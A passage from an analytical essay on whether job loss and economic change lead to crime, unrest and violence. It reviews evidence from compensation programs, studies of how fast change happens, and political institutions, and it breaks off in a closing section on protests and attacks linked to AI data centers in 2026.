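Retraining gives people a new way to earn a living, but the benefit arrives late and depends on work being available. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan tested it in Liberia after its civil wars, with more than a thousand men, mostly former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided who was offered several months of farm training, counseling, and tools and supplies worth about $125. Fourteen months after the program ended, men who had accepted the offer farmed more, earned more, and spent about a fifth fewer hours on illegal work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in neighboring Ivory Coast, where a war broke out during the study.

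Some of the men never received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment instead. These men reduced their illegal and mercenary activity the most, since the coming payment gave them a reason to stay out of trouble. Training without supplies or money seems to have had little effect. The comparison between men who did and didn't receive supplies is less reliable than the main result, because a supply problem rather than the lottery determined who was in each group.

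The evidence on American retraining programs concerns votes rather than violence. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers who lost their jobs to imports could apply for training and income support. Yotam Margalit found that trade-related job losses cost President George W. Bush votes in 2004, but fewer in places where the government had approved more of the applications.

### Aid that attracted attacks

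A development program can also give rebels something to attack. In the Philippines, the government and the World Bank paid for roads, schools and water systems that villagers chose at public meetings. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each province qualified. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found in 2014 that conflict deaths rose sharply in municipalities that barely qualified, compared with those that barely missed out. Most of the increase came while officials and villagers were still preparing the projects, before much money had arrived. Crost, Felter and Johnston conclude that the rebels attacked to stop projects that would have weakened their local support.

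Two years later the same researchers studied cash payments to poor Filipino families who kept their children in school and took them to health checks. The government chose by lottery which villages would get payments first. During the first nine months, these villages had fewer conflict incidents than villages without payments, and the rebels had less influence there. The two programs may have had different results partly because rebels can attack public meetings and building sites more easily than they can stop payments to thousands of mothers. But the programs also ran in different places and years, so the form of the aid may not be the only reason.

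| Program | Years | Who received it | Effect on crime or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, Brazil | 2009–14 | Men dismissed from registered jobs | 21 percent fewer prosecutions for six months, then no effect |
| Relief, United States | 1930–40 | Poor families in 81 cities | About 1.5 percent less property crime for 10 percent more spending |
| Job guarantee, India | From 2006 | Rural households, about 70 percent of the population | More conflict deaths in the first year, then less violence |
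| Farm training and supplies, Liberia | 2009–11 | More than 1,000 men, mostly former fighters | About a fifth fewer hours of illegal work |
| Village projects, Philippines | From 2003 | The poorest quarter of municipalities in each province | More conflict deaths |
| Cash for poor families, Philippines | From 2009 | Families in villages chosen by lottery | Fewer conflict incidents for at least nine months |

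### When money replaced the wage but not the job

None of these programs covered a community that had lost its main employer. That happened in the 1990s to Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two oil towns in Argentine Patagonia. The state oil company, YPF, had provided the towns with jobs, housing, health care and sports clubs. YPF cut its total workforce from about 51,000 in 1990 to fewer than 6,000 by the middle of the decade as the government privatized it. Many of those who left received large severance payments. In the two towns, many former employees put their money into taxis and small shops, which failed because their neighbors had lost their wages too. In June 1996 thousands of people blocked the highway for days, and during a second blockade in April 1997 the police shot and killed a young woman.

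The government responded with temporary public jobs, and roadblocks spread across the country. The research group Nueva Mayoría counted 140 in 1997 and 2,336 in 2002. By then Argentina was in a depression, with more than a fifth of its workforce unemployed, which explains much of the increase. But Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found that provinces with more roadblocks received more of the funding for these jobs, so people had reason to think that blocking a road would bring more of them.

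East Germany received far more generous support. It lost about a third of its jobs between 1989 and 1993, but West Germany paid for unemployment benefits, early retirement and temporary work. Most household incomes rose, and there was no revolt over the job losses. But crowds attacked the homes of foreign workers and asylum seekers in Hoyerswerda in 1991 and Rostock in 1992, and far-right violence killed 17 people across Germany in 1992.

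The attackers were mostly teenagers and young men, few of whom had lost a long-held job. The number of asylum seekers was also rising quickly, and some of the deadliest attacks were in the prosperous west. Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller later compared German states in the late 1990s and found that differences in unemployment accounted for most of the gap in far-right crime between east and west. Both regions had much the same benefit system by then, so benefits had not removed the effect of unemployment. Most of these crimes were nonviolent, and unemployment was less closely linked to the violent ones.

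### Why payments reduce violence

Payments could ease hardship, so that people no longer need to steal. The Brazilian evidence supports this explanation best. Prosecutions fell while benefits lasted, and arrests rose as soon as the benefits stopped. Job loss also raised prosecutions by 18 percent among sons living with the dismissed worker, although the sons' own chances of having a job had not changed. Britto and colleagues also ruled out idle time as the main cause, because men who qualified for benefits worked less in the following six months than men who didn't, yet committed less crime. This counts against the suggestion that American work relief reduced crime by keeping people busy, though the two studies are too different to settle the matter.

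Financial hardship can't explain all of the crime that follows job loss, because in Brazil offenses that bring in no money also increased. Prosecutions rose by 44 percent for disobeying officials and by 28 percent for killings unconnected to another crime. Britto and colleagues attribute these increases to stress. Money can relieve some of that stress, but probably not the part that comes from losing a position or coworkers.

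Payments could also raise the opportunity cost of crime, but only if committing a crime means losing the payment. Suppose a man has lost his job and can earn 90 a week on average from smuggling, after allowing for the risk of arrest. A benefit of 80 that he keeps whatever he does leaves the gain from smuggling at 90. If he has a one-in-five chance of being arrested and would then lose a week's benefit, the gain falls by 0.2 × 80 = 16, to 74. If he has to spend the week on a public works site to get the 80, and so can't smuggle as well, the gain is only 10. Benefits in Brazil did not stop when the police arrested the recipient, so opportunity cost is unlikely to explain their effect. It is a much better fit for the Liberian men who were waiting for a payment. India's guarantee also requires people to turn up for work, but only for 100 days a year.

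The third possibility is that payments divide people who might otherwise protest together, as Vanhuysse argues early pensions did in Poland and Hungary. The program evaluations don't test this, because they measure crime and attacks by armed groups rather than strikes or marches. Argentina's experience suggests that the effect depends on who hands out the payments. Some organizations of the unemployed there received public jobs to distribute and gave them to members who came to the roadblocks, so the jobs helped hold the protest movement together. Hungarian workers, by contrast, could apply for early retirement individually.

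## Does faster change cause more violence?

Compensation is expensive, so a government could try to slow an economic change instead. That would help keep the peace only if speed itself makes violence more likely. Speed here means the share of workers who lose their work each year, and size means the total share who lose it. A change in which 20 percent of workers lose their work is the same size whether it takes 4 years or 40, but it is ten times as fast if it takes 4.

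### Why speed might matter

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that fast growth pulls people out of the families, castes and guilds that had given them a place. The winners want political power to match their new money, and the losers resent their fall. Olson was disagreeing with American officials, who promoted foreign aid in the early 1960s in the belief that growth would keep poor countries peaceful.

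Most people can also become poorer while the economy grows. Suppose five households earn 10 each, and growth raises two to 25 and lowers the other three to 8. Average income rises from 10 to 14.8, but the middle household now earns 8. Olson added that fast growth requires heavy investment, which leaves less to consume, and that prices often rise faster than wages during fast growth.

*Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay in The American Interest that borrows Olson's title, recounts his advice that the United States should help poor countries grow slowly and steadily. It also points out that some of his evidence was bad. He treated a rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s as a sign of instability, although the Communists controlled those elections. Olson thought his argument fit the United States and Canada least, because their institutions had developed amid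 rapid change from the beginning.

The political scientist James Davies had proposed a different sequence in 1962. In his "J-curve", living standards rise for years and people come to expect further gains. Then living standards fall sharply, and people revolt because they get less than they expected. His cases included Russia in 1917 and Egypt in 1952. Olson saw no contradiction, since his own theory was about why growth destabilizes a country and Davies's was about when the revolt comes. Latvia's protests of 2009, after years of growth, also fit Davies's pattern.

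Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) argues that violence depends on how fast a society changes relative to the growth of its political institutions. Schools, cities and newspapers draw new groups into politics, a process Huntington called social mobilization. If parties and legislatures can't absorb these groups' demands, the result is riots, coups and insurgency. He cited estimates by the historian Cyril Black that leaders committed to modernization took 183 years to consolidate their hold in England and 89 years in the United States, but only 29 on average in 21 countries that began in the early twentieth century. Slower change did not prevent violence in the United States, where this period ended in 1865 with a civil war that had killed more than 600,000 people.

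### Growth, schooling and deaths

Huntington's main evidence was a correlation of 0.65, across 67 countries, between the rate of modernization from 1935 to 1962 and political instability from 1955 to 1961. The measure of modernization combined changes such as growth in schooling, cities, radio ownership and national income. Faster growth in primary schooling went with more instability (0.61), but faster growth in national income went with less (−0.34). Many countries that expanded their schools quickly in those years had also just become independent, and recent independence raises the risk of civil war for other reasons.

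Huntington also compared growth in output per head with deaths from domestic political violence in 53 countries between 1950 and 1962. Among the 20 countries where growth was below 2 percent a year, 12 had at least 10 deaths per million people. Among the 16 where it was 4 percent or more, only 3 did, and none of the seven fastest-growing countries did. Violence damages economies, so it probably caused some of the slow growth. But the pattern is the opposite of what Olson's theory predicts, and Huntington conceded that any link between growth and instability must be complicated.

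In *Income Growth and Revolutions*, Knutsen (2014) tested the J-curve on 150 countries from 1919 to 2003. Revolutions were more frequent after a boom followed by a bust, but largely because of the bust. Slow growth over a short period made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely, regardless of what came before. This supports Davies's claim about the bust but suggests that the boom before it adds little, and that fast decline is more dangerous than fast growth. However, neither test measures how many people had to change their work, and a country can grow quickly while one of its industries disappears.

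### Hardship without organization

In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (1973), the sociologist Charles Tilly objected that Huntington had mostly compared different countries over a few years. Showing that speed matters requires following the same country as change speeds up and slows down. Tilly's team did this for several European countries and found either no relationship between the pace of change and violent conflict or a negative one. In France after 1830, collective violence tended to be lower during periods of rapid urbanization. Cities grow fastest when they have jobs to offer, so prosperity may partly explain this.

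Tilly also cited Ted Gurr's study of more than 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 countries and territories between 1961 and 1965. The pace of industrialization and urbanization no longer helped explain strife once Gurr accounted for conditions such as discrimination, separatism and foreign support for dissidents.

Tilly's explanation is that hardship rarely produces revolt without organization. People can make demands of a government only once they jointly control something useful, such as money, labor, weapons or information. A revolution also needs a rival group that claims the right to govern, substantial support for that claim, and a government that can't or won't suppress it. People who have just lost their work and moved to a strange city may have many grievances but no organization or shared resources. Fast change could therefore reduce collective violence for a while by scattering the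 people most likely to take part. The first real revolution of 1848 broke out in Sicily, which was poor and had little industry. The closing of its university had freed students for politics, and other groups were ready to join them.

This fits the cases of the telephone operators, who had no strong union and did not riot, and the Romanian miners, who had one and marched on the capital. Tilly warned that his argument was based on modern European experience and might not apply elsewhere. It is also about collective action, and people can rob or kill without organizing, so the speed of change could still affect crime.

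### Fast and slow privatization

The closest thing to a direct test of speed compares governments that sold state firms quickly after communism with those that did so over many years. It measures deaths from all causes, many of them from heart disease or heavy drinking, so it does not test whether faster change causes unrest.

*Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It defined mass privatization as transferring at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatization was associated with 12.8 percent higher death rates among men aged 15 to 59. The paper suggested unemployment as one reason, because male unemployment was also much higher after these programs. In countries where more than 45 percent of people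 belonged to a social organization, mass privatization had no clear link with deaths.

In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) re-examined the link between mass privatization and deaths and found it fragile. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they recoded one measure of privatization to match its published definition, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and let each country have its own long-term trend. Each change weakened the link, and any two together removed it. They also found no effect on deaths across Russian regions in the early 1990s and little sign that privatization raised deaths through unemployment. Christopher Gerry and colleagues used the original data in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?* and also rejected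 the finding.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, replied that their critics had committed "data torture" and had taken money from organizations that supported privatization. The funding doesn't affect whether the original measure was coded correctly. The critics' use of country trends is more open to question, because a trend fitted to a short series can absorb part of a real effect.

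A later study, *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017), compared Russian towns instead of countries. The team, which included Stuckler, King and McKee, chose 20 towns that each depended on one company. In ten of them, at least 90 percent of the company's shares left state ownership within two years. In the other ten, matched on conditions such as population, income and earlier death rates, less than half did. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Death rates among working-age men were 13 percent higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 1 to 26 percent.

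Since the speed of privatization varied only between towns, the result rests on 20 cases, and the true margin of error may be wider. The gap was about as large in 1999–2006 as in 1992–98, which could mean lasting harm or a difference between the towns that the matching missed. About 13 percent of the men in each group had been unemployed in the 1990s, so unemployment probably doesn't explain the gap. Fast privatization may well have caused deaths in Russia, but the evidence is divided. Its connection to violence is weak and comes from a separate comparison of countries, cited by Azarova and colleagues, that linked mass privatization with homicide among other causes of death.

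### Twelve episodes compared

The historical episodes allow a rougher test that does include violence. The table lists, from fastest to slowest, those with a usable estimate of how many people lost their work. The yearly rate is the share displaced divided by the number of years.

| Episode | Share of workers displaced | Years | Yearly rate | Violence | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
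| East Germany, 1989–93 | 33% | 4 | 8.3% | Far-right attacks | 0.2 in 1992, all Germany |
| Hungary, 1989–96 | 25% | 7 | 3.6% | Very little | None on record by 1993 |
| Poland, 1989–96 | 14% | 7 | 2.0% | Strikes, occasional clashes | 0.03 by 1993 |
| Russia outside Chechnya, 1990–98 | 15% | 8 | 1.9% | Homicide | About 180 extra in 1994 alone |
| Hard-hit Mexican towns, 2007–10 | 5% of nonfarm workers | 3 | 1.7% | Drug killings | About 54 extra a year |
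| China, mid-1990s to about 2005 | At least 15% of urban workers | About 10 | At least 1.5% | Road blockades, some riots | No reliable count |
| English threshing, 1810–30 | At most 10% | 20 | 0.5% | Arson, machine-breaking | 1.4 |
| American farms, 1910–70 | 21% | 60 | 0.35% | Attacks on sharecroppers' unions | No reliable count |
| Kenyan squatters, 1946–52 | 2% of the population | 6 | 0.3% | Insurgency, executions | About 2,000 to 9,000 |
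| United States, Chinese imports, 1999–2011 | Under 2% | 12 | Under 0.2% | Some property crime | None known |
| British docks, mid-1960s to 1989 | 0.2% | 24 | 0.01% | Picket-line clashes | None known |
| American dial telephones, 1919–78 | 0.4% | 59 | 0.007% | None known | None known |

The English row shows how much judgment goes into each figure. Farm workers were 39 percent of workers in the average parish, and threshing had occupied up to a quarter of them, so the machines threatened the winter work of at most

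0.39 × 0.25 ≈ 10 percent

of workers. The machines spread mainly between 1810 and 1830, which gives 10 / 20 = 0.5 percent a year. One rioter died in the riots and the government hanged 19 more people. England and Wales had about 13.9 million inhabitants in 1831, so the death rate was 20 / 13.9 ≈ 1.4 per million. Without the hangings it would be 0.07. If the machines had spread mostly in the 1820s, the yearly rate would double.

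Neither speed nor size predicts deaths well. Ten of the episodes have a figure for deaths, counting "none" as zero. Across these ten, the rank correlation with deaths is about 0.30 for size and about 0.26 for speed. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the episodes in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With ten cases, it has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

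The table can't separate the two explanations either, because its large changes were mostly also its fast ones. Ranking the ten episodes by size gives nearly the same order as ranking them by speed (the correlation is 0.96). American farming is the best example of a large, slow change, but nobody has a reliable count of its deaths.

Kenya, by far the deadliest case, had one of the smallest shares of people displaced. The loss was more concentrated than the national share suggests, since the evictions displaced about a tenth of all Kikuyu. But even among the Kikuyu, the rate was 1.7 percent a year, slower than the loss of work in Poland, so speed can't explain the difference in deaths.

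The sample has only twelve cases, and they are not independent, since four come from the collapse of European communism. It also includes only cases where someone recorded the job losses. Algeria and Yugoslavia are left out because they lack a figure for displaced workers, although their wars killed thousands of people per million. Albania, which had about 600 deaths per million in 1997, is left out because people there lost savings rather than jobs. Including these three would make the link between job loss and deaths look even weaker if their job losses were small, and stronger if they were large.

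### What retirement can absorb

Speed may still matter above some threshold, as the size of budget cuts seems to have done in Europe. For jobs, one possible threshold is the share of workers who retire each year, about 2.5 percent, because an economy could lose jobs at that rate without dismissing anyone.

That limit holds only if the losses are spread evenly. If they all fall on occupations with 10 percent of the workforce, retirement absorbs at most 0.25 percent of all jobs a year. Absorbing losses this way also requires employers to stop hiring, which moves the loss from older workers to the young people who would have replaced them. Young people are less able than older workers to organize a strike, but commit more crime.

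Early pensions can raise the limit. In Hungary, additional retirements came to about 7 percent of working-age people over seven years, or 1 percent a year. Adding ordinary retirement brings the total to about 3.5 percent a year, close to the 3.6 percent of contributors that the pension system lost annually. The match is partly coincidence, because the two figures are percentages of different groups and many Hungarians did lose their jobs. Employment in East Germany fell more than twice as fast, and the region had to rely on West German money and on migration to the west.

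Violence can break out even when jobs disappear more slowly than workers retire. Retirement among English farm workers could have absorbed a loss of about 1 percent of all jobs a year (0.39 × 2.5), twice the rate at which threshing machines were taking work. But the laborers' sons also needed jobs, and much of the south had little other work. Where other employers are hiring, an occupation can shrink much faster without dismissals because far more people leave each year than retire, as happened with telephone operators.

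## Which political institutions keep economic conflict peaceful?

When jobs disappear faster than workers retire, a country has to decide who bears the loss. Poland did so mostly through elections, strikes and pension laws, while in Albania in 1997 crowds armed themselves with looted rifles. The degree of hardship and the speed of economic change don't explain such differences well. Many political scientists and economists attribute them to institutions: elections, limits on what a government can do alone, unions, courts, and police who don't shoot at crowds.

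### How a loss becomes a bargain

Elections and executive constraints give people who lose from an economic change a less risky way to fight back than violence. Voters can remove a government, and people who lose one election have a reason to wait for the next. Executive constraints, the limits that courts and legislatures place on a government, keep the winners from simply banning the losing party or taking its supporters' property. These limits may also reduce the unrest that follows budget cuts, though the two versions of Ponticelli and Voth's paper differ on this.

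American labor law shows how elections can replace violent strikes. Before 1935, workers whose employer refused to recognize their union usually had to strike, and violent strikes were often over recognition. The National Labor Relations Act of that year created a board that held secret ballots in workplaces, and employers had to bargain with any union that won. The violence did not stop immediately. In May 1937, seven weeks after the Supreme Court upheld the law, Chicago police killed ten people at a demonstration against a steel company that still refused to sign a contract.

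A signed labor contract usually rules out strikes until it expires and sends disputes about its meaning to an arbitrator. Sweden's 1938 agreement set up bargaining procedures for much of the country's industry. Courts can help enforce such agreements, but only if both sides trust them. American judges banned strikes and pickets so often that Congress restricted their power to do so in 1932. Police restraint also matters, because soldiers, police and guards did most of the known killing in American strikes. If they had fired less often, fewer people would have died even with the same number of strikes.

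### Why elites extended the vote

Rulers have to accept these limits on their power, and it is not obvious why they would. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an explanation in 2000 and 2001. Poor people can seldom threaten their rulers because revolts are hard to organize, but occasionally, perhaps after a bad harvest, they can. Rulers could then offer relief, though everyone knows they can stop paying once the crowds go home. Extending the vote is a more believable promise because it is harder to take back.

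Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in one year out of ten, and the elite offers them relief worth 10 in that year. A revolt would destroy a lot of wealth but leave the poor 3 better off every year, or 30 over the decade, so the relief isn't enough to prevent it. If the poor could vote and used their votes to gain 4 a year through taxes, they would get 40 over the decade without fighting. The elite would pay 40 but keep the rest of its wealth.

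Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this idea on England's Reform Act of 1832. England held one general election in the summer of 1830, before most of the Swing riots, and another in the spring of 1831, after them. Between the two, the Whigs, the party that favored a limited extension of the vote, won a Commons vote on their reform bill by 302 to 301, so the second election was close to a referendum on reform.

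The average English constituency had 9.5 riots within ten kilometers. The Whigs and their Radical allies gained more where more riots had occurred nearby, and their average share of seats rose from 43 to 57 percent. By Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate, the riots caused about half of this rise. Nearby riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, so these places had probably not already been turning toward reform.

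Their other methods give effects two to five times as large. If the simplest estimate explains half of the rise, the larger ones explain between all of it and two and a half times as much. Estimates that exceed the whole rise can be right only if the Whigs would have lost seats without the riots. One of the methods uses travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots, to predict how many riots a constituency had. But Sevenoaks is near London, and distance from the capital may have affected votes in other ways.

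The Act fits the theory less well than the election does. It raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, mainly by adding town householders whose property was worth at least ten pounds a year. The farm laborers who had rioted did not get the vote, and most had to wait until 1884. The reformed Parliament then cut their poor relief in 1834. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would break any ties between radical leaders and the poor. If so, the Act worked by dividing potential protesters, as early pensions may have done in Poland and Hungary.

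Violence also had less effect on politicians than on voters. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), by the same two economists, examines the 302 to 301 vote and finds that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also supported the bill because their counties would gain seats. Violent unrest had some influence on members in urban areas and none on those in rural areas.

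The pattern may extend beyond England. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* summarizes research by Aidt, Leon and colleagues on nineteenth-century Europe and on Africa, and concludes that credible threats of revolution regularly led to democratic reform. But evidence that unrest leads to reform doesn't show that reform keeps later conflicts peaceful.

### How much power is worth

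Besley and Persson (2010), in *The Logic of Political Violence*, built a model of why the same economic shock leads to violence in one country and not in another. Two groups compete for power. The group in government collects revenue, pays for public services and hands out what remains. Institutions determine how much of that remainder it has to share. If *s* is the share that goes to the group out of power, winning power is worth

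(1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*

of the money. Suppose there is 100 to hand out. If *s* is 0.1, the winners get 90 and the losers 10, so taking power is worth 80. If *s* is 0.45, it is worth only 10. If the groups share equally, nobody gains by fighting, however poor they are.

Oil revenue or foreign aid increases the money to fight over, and falling wages make fighters cheaper. As the money rises relative to wages, a country in the model moves from peace to repression, when only the government uses force, and then to civil war. In this model, the wages people give up to fight matter only where institutions let the winners keep most of the money.

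To test the model, Besley and Persson followed countries over time. They used natural disasters, which lower wages and bring in aid, and seats on the United Nations Security Council during the Cold War, which brought in aid without a disaster. Both made repression or civil war more likely, but only in countries with weak institutions. Most of the effect seems to come from aid, so the evidence that groups fight over money is better than the evidence that low wages lead to violence by making fighters cheaper to recruit. But countries with strong institutions also tend to be richer, and may cope better with a disaster for that reason. The model leaves out strikes and riots.

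Institutions may also affect how large an economic loss becomes. Rodrik (1998), in *Where Did All The Growth Go*, asked why growth collapsed in so many countries after the mid-1970s, when oil prices changed sharply and other outside shocks hit. Growth fell most in countries that had deep social divisions, such as high inequality or many rival ethnic groups, and weak courts, democratic rights and safety nets. In Rodrik's account, a shock leaves less income to share, and if groups can't agree on who should take the cut, the government may put off the decision by borrowing or printing money. A loss of 5 percent of income could then grow to 10 percent. These are comparisons between countries, and economic collapse can also weaken courts and safety nets, so causation may partly run the other way. Rodrik studied growth rather than violence, but Knutsen found that slow growth makes revolutions more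 likely.

### Four facts about a country

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model that the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, built to forecast which countries would become unstable. The researchers defined instability as civil war, mass killing by a government, or the sudden collapse of democracy or of the state, even without bloodshed. They counted 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003, and one began in about 1.9 percent of country-years.

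The team compared each unstable country with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, using data from two years before the instability began. A model using four factors classified about 80 percent of the cases correctly: infant mortality relative to the world average, armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, severe state discrimination against a minority, and the type of regime. A model using Fearon and Laitin's variables classified about 71 percent correctly.

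Regime type mattered most. The table shows each type's odds relative to a full autocracy, with the other three conditions held equal.

| Type of regime | Examples | Odds of any instability | Odds of civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | North Korea, Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | Singapore, Jordan | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Partial democracy without factional politics | Varied | 6.2 | 2.7, could be chance |
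| Partial democracy with factional politics | Thailand before its 2006 coup | 36.9 | 28.5 |
| Full democracy | Rich democracies, Costa Rica | 2.7, could be chance | 1.7, could be chance |

If a full autocracy had a 0.3 percent chance of instability, a partial democracy with factional politics would have a chance of about 10 percent. The margin of error is wide. The partial democracy's odds of instability, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, could be about 13 to 101 times those of a full autocracy.

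Politics is factional in this sense when rival blocs pursue narrow interests, refuse to compromise and treat each election as winner-take-all. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the ratings count some low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, as a sign of factional politics, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, the effect of regime type barely changed. This answers much of the objection, though those measures may miss the small incidents that influenced the ratings.

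Adding measures of inflation, recession, public debt and inequality did not improve the forecasts. This is evidence that institutions matter more than economic conditions, but the forecasts used data from two years earlier, so they can't capture a shock that leads to violence within months, as Albania's financial collapse did. Economic trouble may also have made politics factional in the first place.

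### How well the forecasts held up

Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on 1995 to 2004, estimating its weights each time only from earlier years. Instability began 21 times, and in 18 of those cases the country was in the fifth of countries with the highest estimated risk. But another 233 country-years in that top fifth passed without trouble. A country there had a chance of instability of

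18 / (18 + 233) ≈ 7 percent,

compared with 0.3 percent for the rest. The model was good at finding the dangerous group, but about 93 percent of its warnings were false alarms.

The test was also less strict than it sounds, because 17 of the 21 episodes were in the data that the team had used to choose the four variables. Three of the four new episodes were in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four is a very small sample.

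Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked in exactly those ten years and was relatively poor afterward. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which began in autocracies, don't fully explain the decline, and the paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. Partial democracies may have changed too. According to *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, moves toward democracy outside the West were rare and usually short-lived before 1985, so older data may exaggerate how fragile partial democracies are now.

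### Did reform avert revolution?

Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, argue that reform can stop a crisis from turning into a revolution. From a sample of 168 historical crises, they chose four that ended fairly mildly: early republican Rome, England from 1819 to 1838, Russia under Alexander II from 1855 to 1881, and the United States from 1914 to 1939. In each, they see hardship and protest, followed by broad reforms that enough powerful people supported even though they had to give something up. They think reform works best early, before rivalry within the elite and state debt make it harder.

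Part of the English evidence is wrong. Campaigners published the People's Charter, which demanded the vote for all men, in 1838, and Parliament rejected petitions for it three times. Hoyer and colleagues write that it passed in 1838. Soldiers killed about 20 of its supporters at Newport, in Wales, in 1839. The 1867 Act gave the vote to many working men in towns but not to most farm laborers, although Hoyer and colleagues write that all male citizens had the vote from that year. Parliament refused most of what the protesters wanted, and England still avoided a revolution.

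Russia is a weaker example still. Alexander II freed the serfs, peasants tied to a landowner's estate, in 1861, but they had to pay for their land over decades. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen found that unrest rose sharply among former serfs after the reform, compared with peasants who had not been serfs. Thousands of people also died in a Polish rising against Russian rule in 1863 and 1864, and revolutionaries assassinated Alexander in 1881. Hoyer and colleagues accept that his reforms may only have delayed the crisis that ended in the revolution of 1917. Their American case also includes a peak in political violence around 1920, according to data from Peter Turchin, a member of their team.

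Studying only crises that ended well cannot show whether reform was the reason. Suppose governments reformed early in 40 of the 168 crises, and 12 of those ended mildly. If 38 of the other 128 also ended mildly, the rate would be about 30 percent in both groups, and reform would have made no difference. A historian could still find four reforming governments that escaped revolution. Other reforming governments fell to revolution, including those of Louis XVI, who summoned France's Estates-General in 1789, and the shah of Iran, who began to redistribute land in the early 1960s.

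Hoyer and colleagues say a wider comparison is needed, and they name other possible explanations. All four states had been expanding, and Rome and England could send settlers abroad. But Ireland had more emigration per person than England and also more unrest, so emigration alone was not enough. These cases suggest that reform can help, but they can't show how often it does.

### Quiet by force

Full autocracies are about as stable as full democracies in the Task Force's data. That makes repression look more peaceful than it is, because a government can jail or kill many opponents without starting an episode of instability. Besley and Persson used a separate record of purges, in which a government jails or assassinates its opponents. Outside civil wars, purges occurred in about 7 percent of country-years after 1950. They were most common in countries richer than those where civil war was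 common. Until the early 1990s, purges tended to become less frequent worldwide as civil wars became more frequent. Some of the years that appear peaceful in civil war statistics therefore included one-sided violence by governments.

Repression and reform can also come from the same government, which makes it hard to credit either with keeping the peace. The Whig government that put down the Swing riots also passed the Reform Act, and its Tory opponents tacitly supported the repression.

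Besides killing people, force hides how angry people are, including from the government. The economist Timur Kuran argues that people conceal their willingness to rebel until enough others join in. Suppose one person will march alone, a second will march if one other does, a third if two do, and so on up to a thousand. Nobody marches as long as the police keep the first person at home, but if the police fail once, all thousand can be marching within days. The absence of protest is therefore weak evidence of safety in a country where protest is dangerous.

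In 1982 the Syrian army crushed a revolt in the city of Hama, killing many thousands of people, and the country had no comparable uprising for 29 years. When the government fired on protesters in 2011, it set off a civil war that killed several hundred thousand. China's army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, in Beijing in June 1989, after a year of very high inflation, and its government has kept control for much longer. China also had fast growth and the money to pay many of the people it later laid off, which Syria mostly lacked.

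### Rich democracies and weak states

In a rich democracy with working courts, recognized unions and disciplined police, an economic shock is likely to lead to strikes and changes of government rather than civil war. The West's very low rate of civil war and the Task Force's low estimate for full democracies both support this. But the Task Force's list includes an ethnic war in the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982. Northern Ireland had held elections for fifty years, but the Protestant unionists always won, most of the police were Protestant, and some local electoral boundaries kept Catholics out of power. Its shipyards were in trouble in the 1960s, but so were Glasgow's, and Glasgow had no insurgency. Job losses are more likely to lead to violence when the people who lose their work also expect to lose every election.

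Institutions can also weaken in a rich country. The Polity project, whose ratings the Task Force used, lowered its score for the United States from 10 to 5 between 2015 and 2020, partly because it judged American politics to have become factional. The lower score reclassified the country as a partial democracy. No civil war followed, and the score returned to 8 in 2021. The high odds for factional partial democracies are based mostly on much poorer countries, so nobody knows how far they apply to a rich one.

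In weak states, money alone may make things worse, because if the group in power can keep most of the aid or compensation, larger payments make seizing the government more rewarding. Paying families directly, as the Philippine government did, avoids part of this problem. Elections may not help either if the losers can't trust the courts and police, since the result could be the factional partial democracy that has the highest risk. The Task Force's model ranked Albania in the riskiest tenth of countries. The Task Force dates Albania's instability from the disputed election of May 1996, about eight months before the pyramid schemes collapsed.

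## What unrest has AI caused so far?

The response to AI has mostly been peaceful, as with earlier economic shocks in rich democracies. Americans have demonstrated and voted against AI data centers, and writers and actors have gone on strike over AI. By December 2026 there had also been a few violent attacks, but none by anyone known to have lost a job to AI.

### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a plan for a data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a neighborhood in his district. The gunfire woke him and his eight-year-old son but hurt neither, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The attacker left a note on the doorstep with the words "No Data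 Centers".

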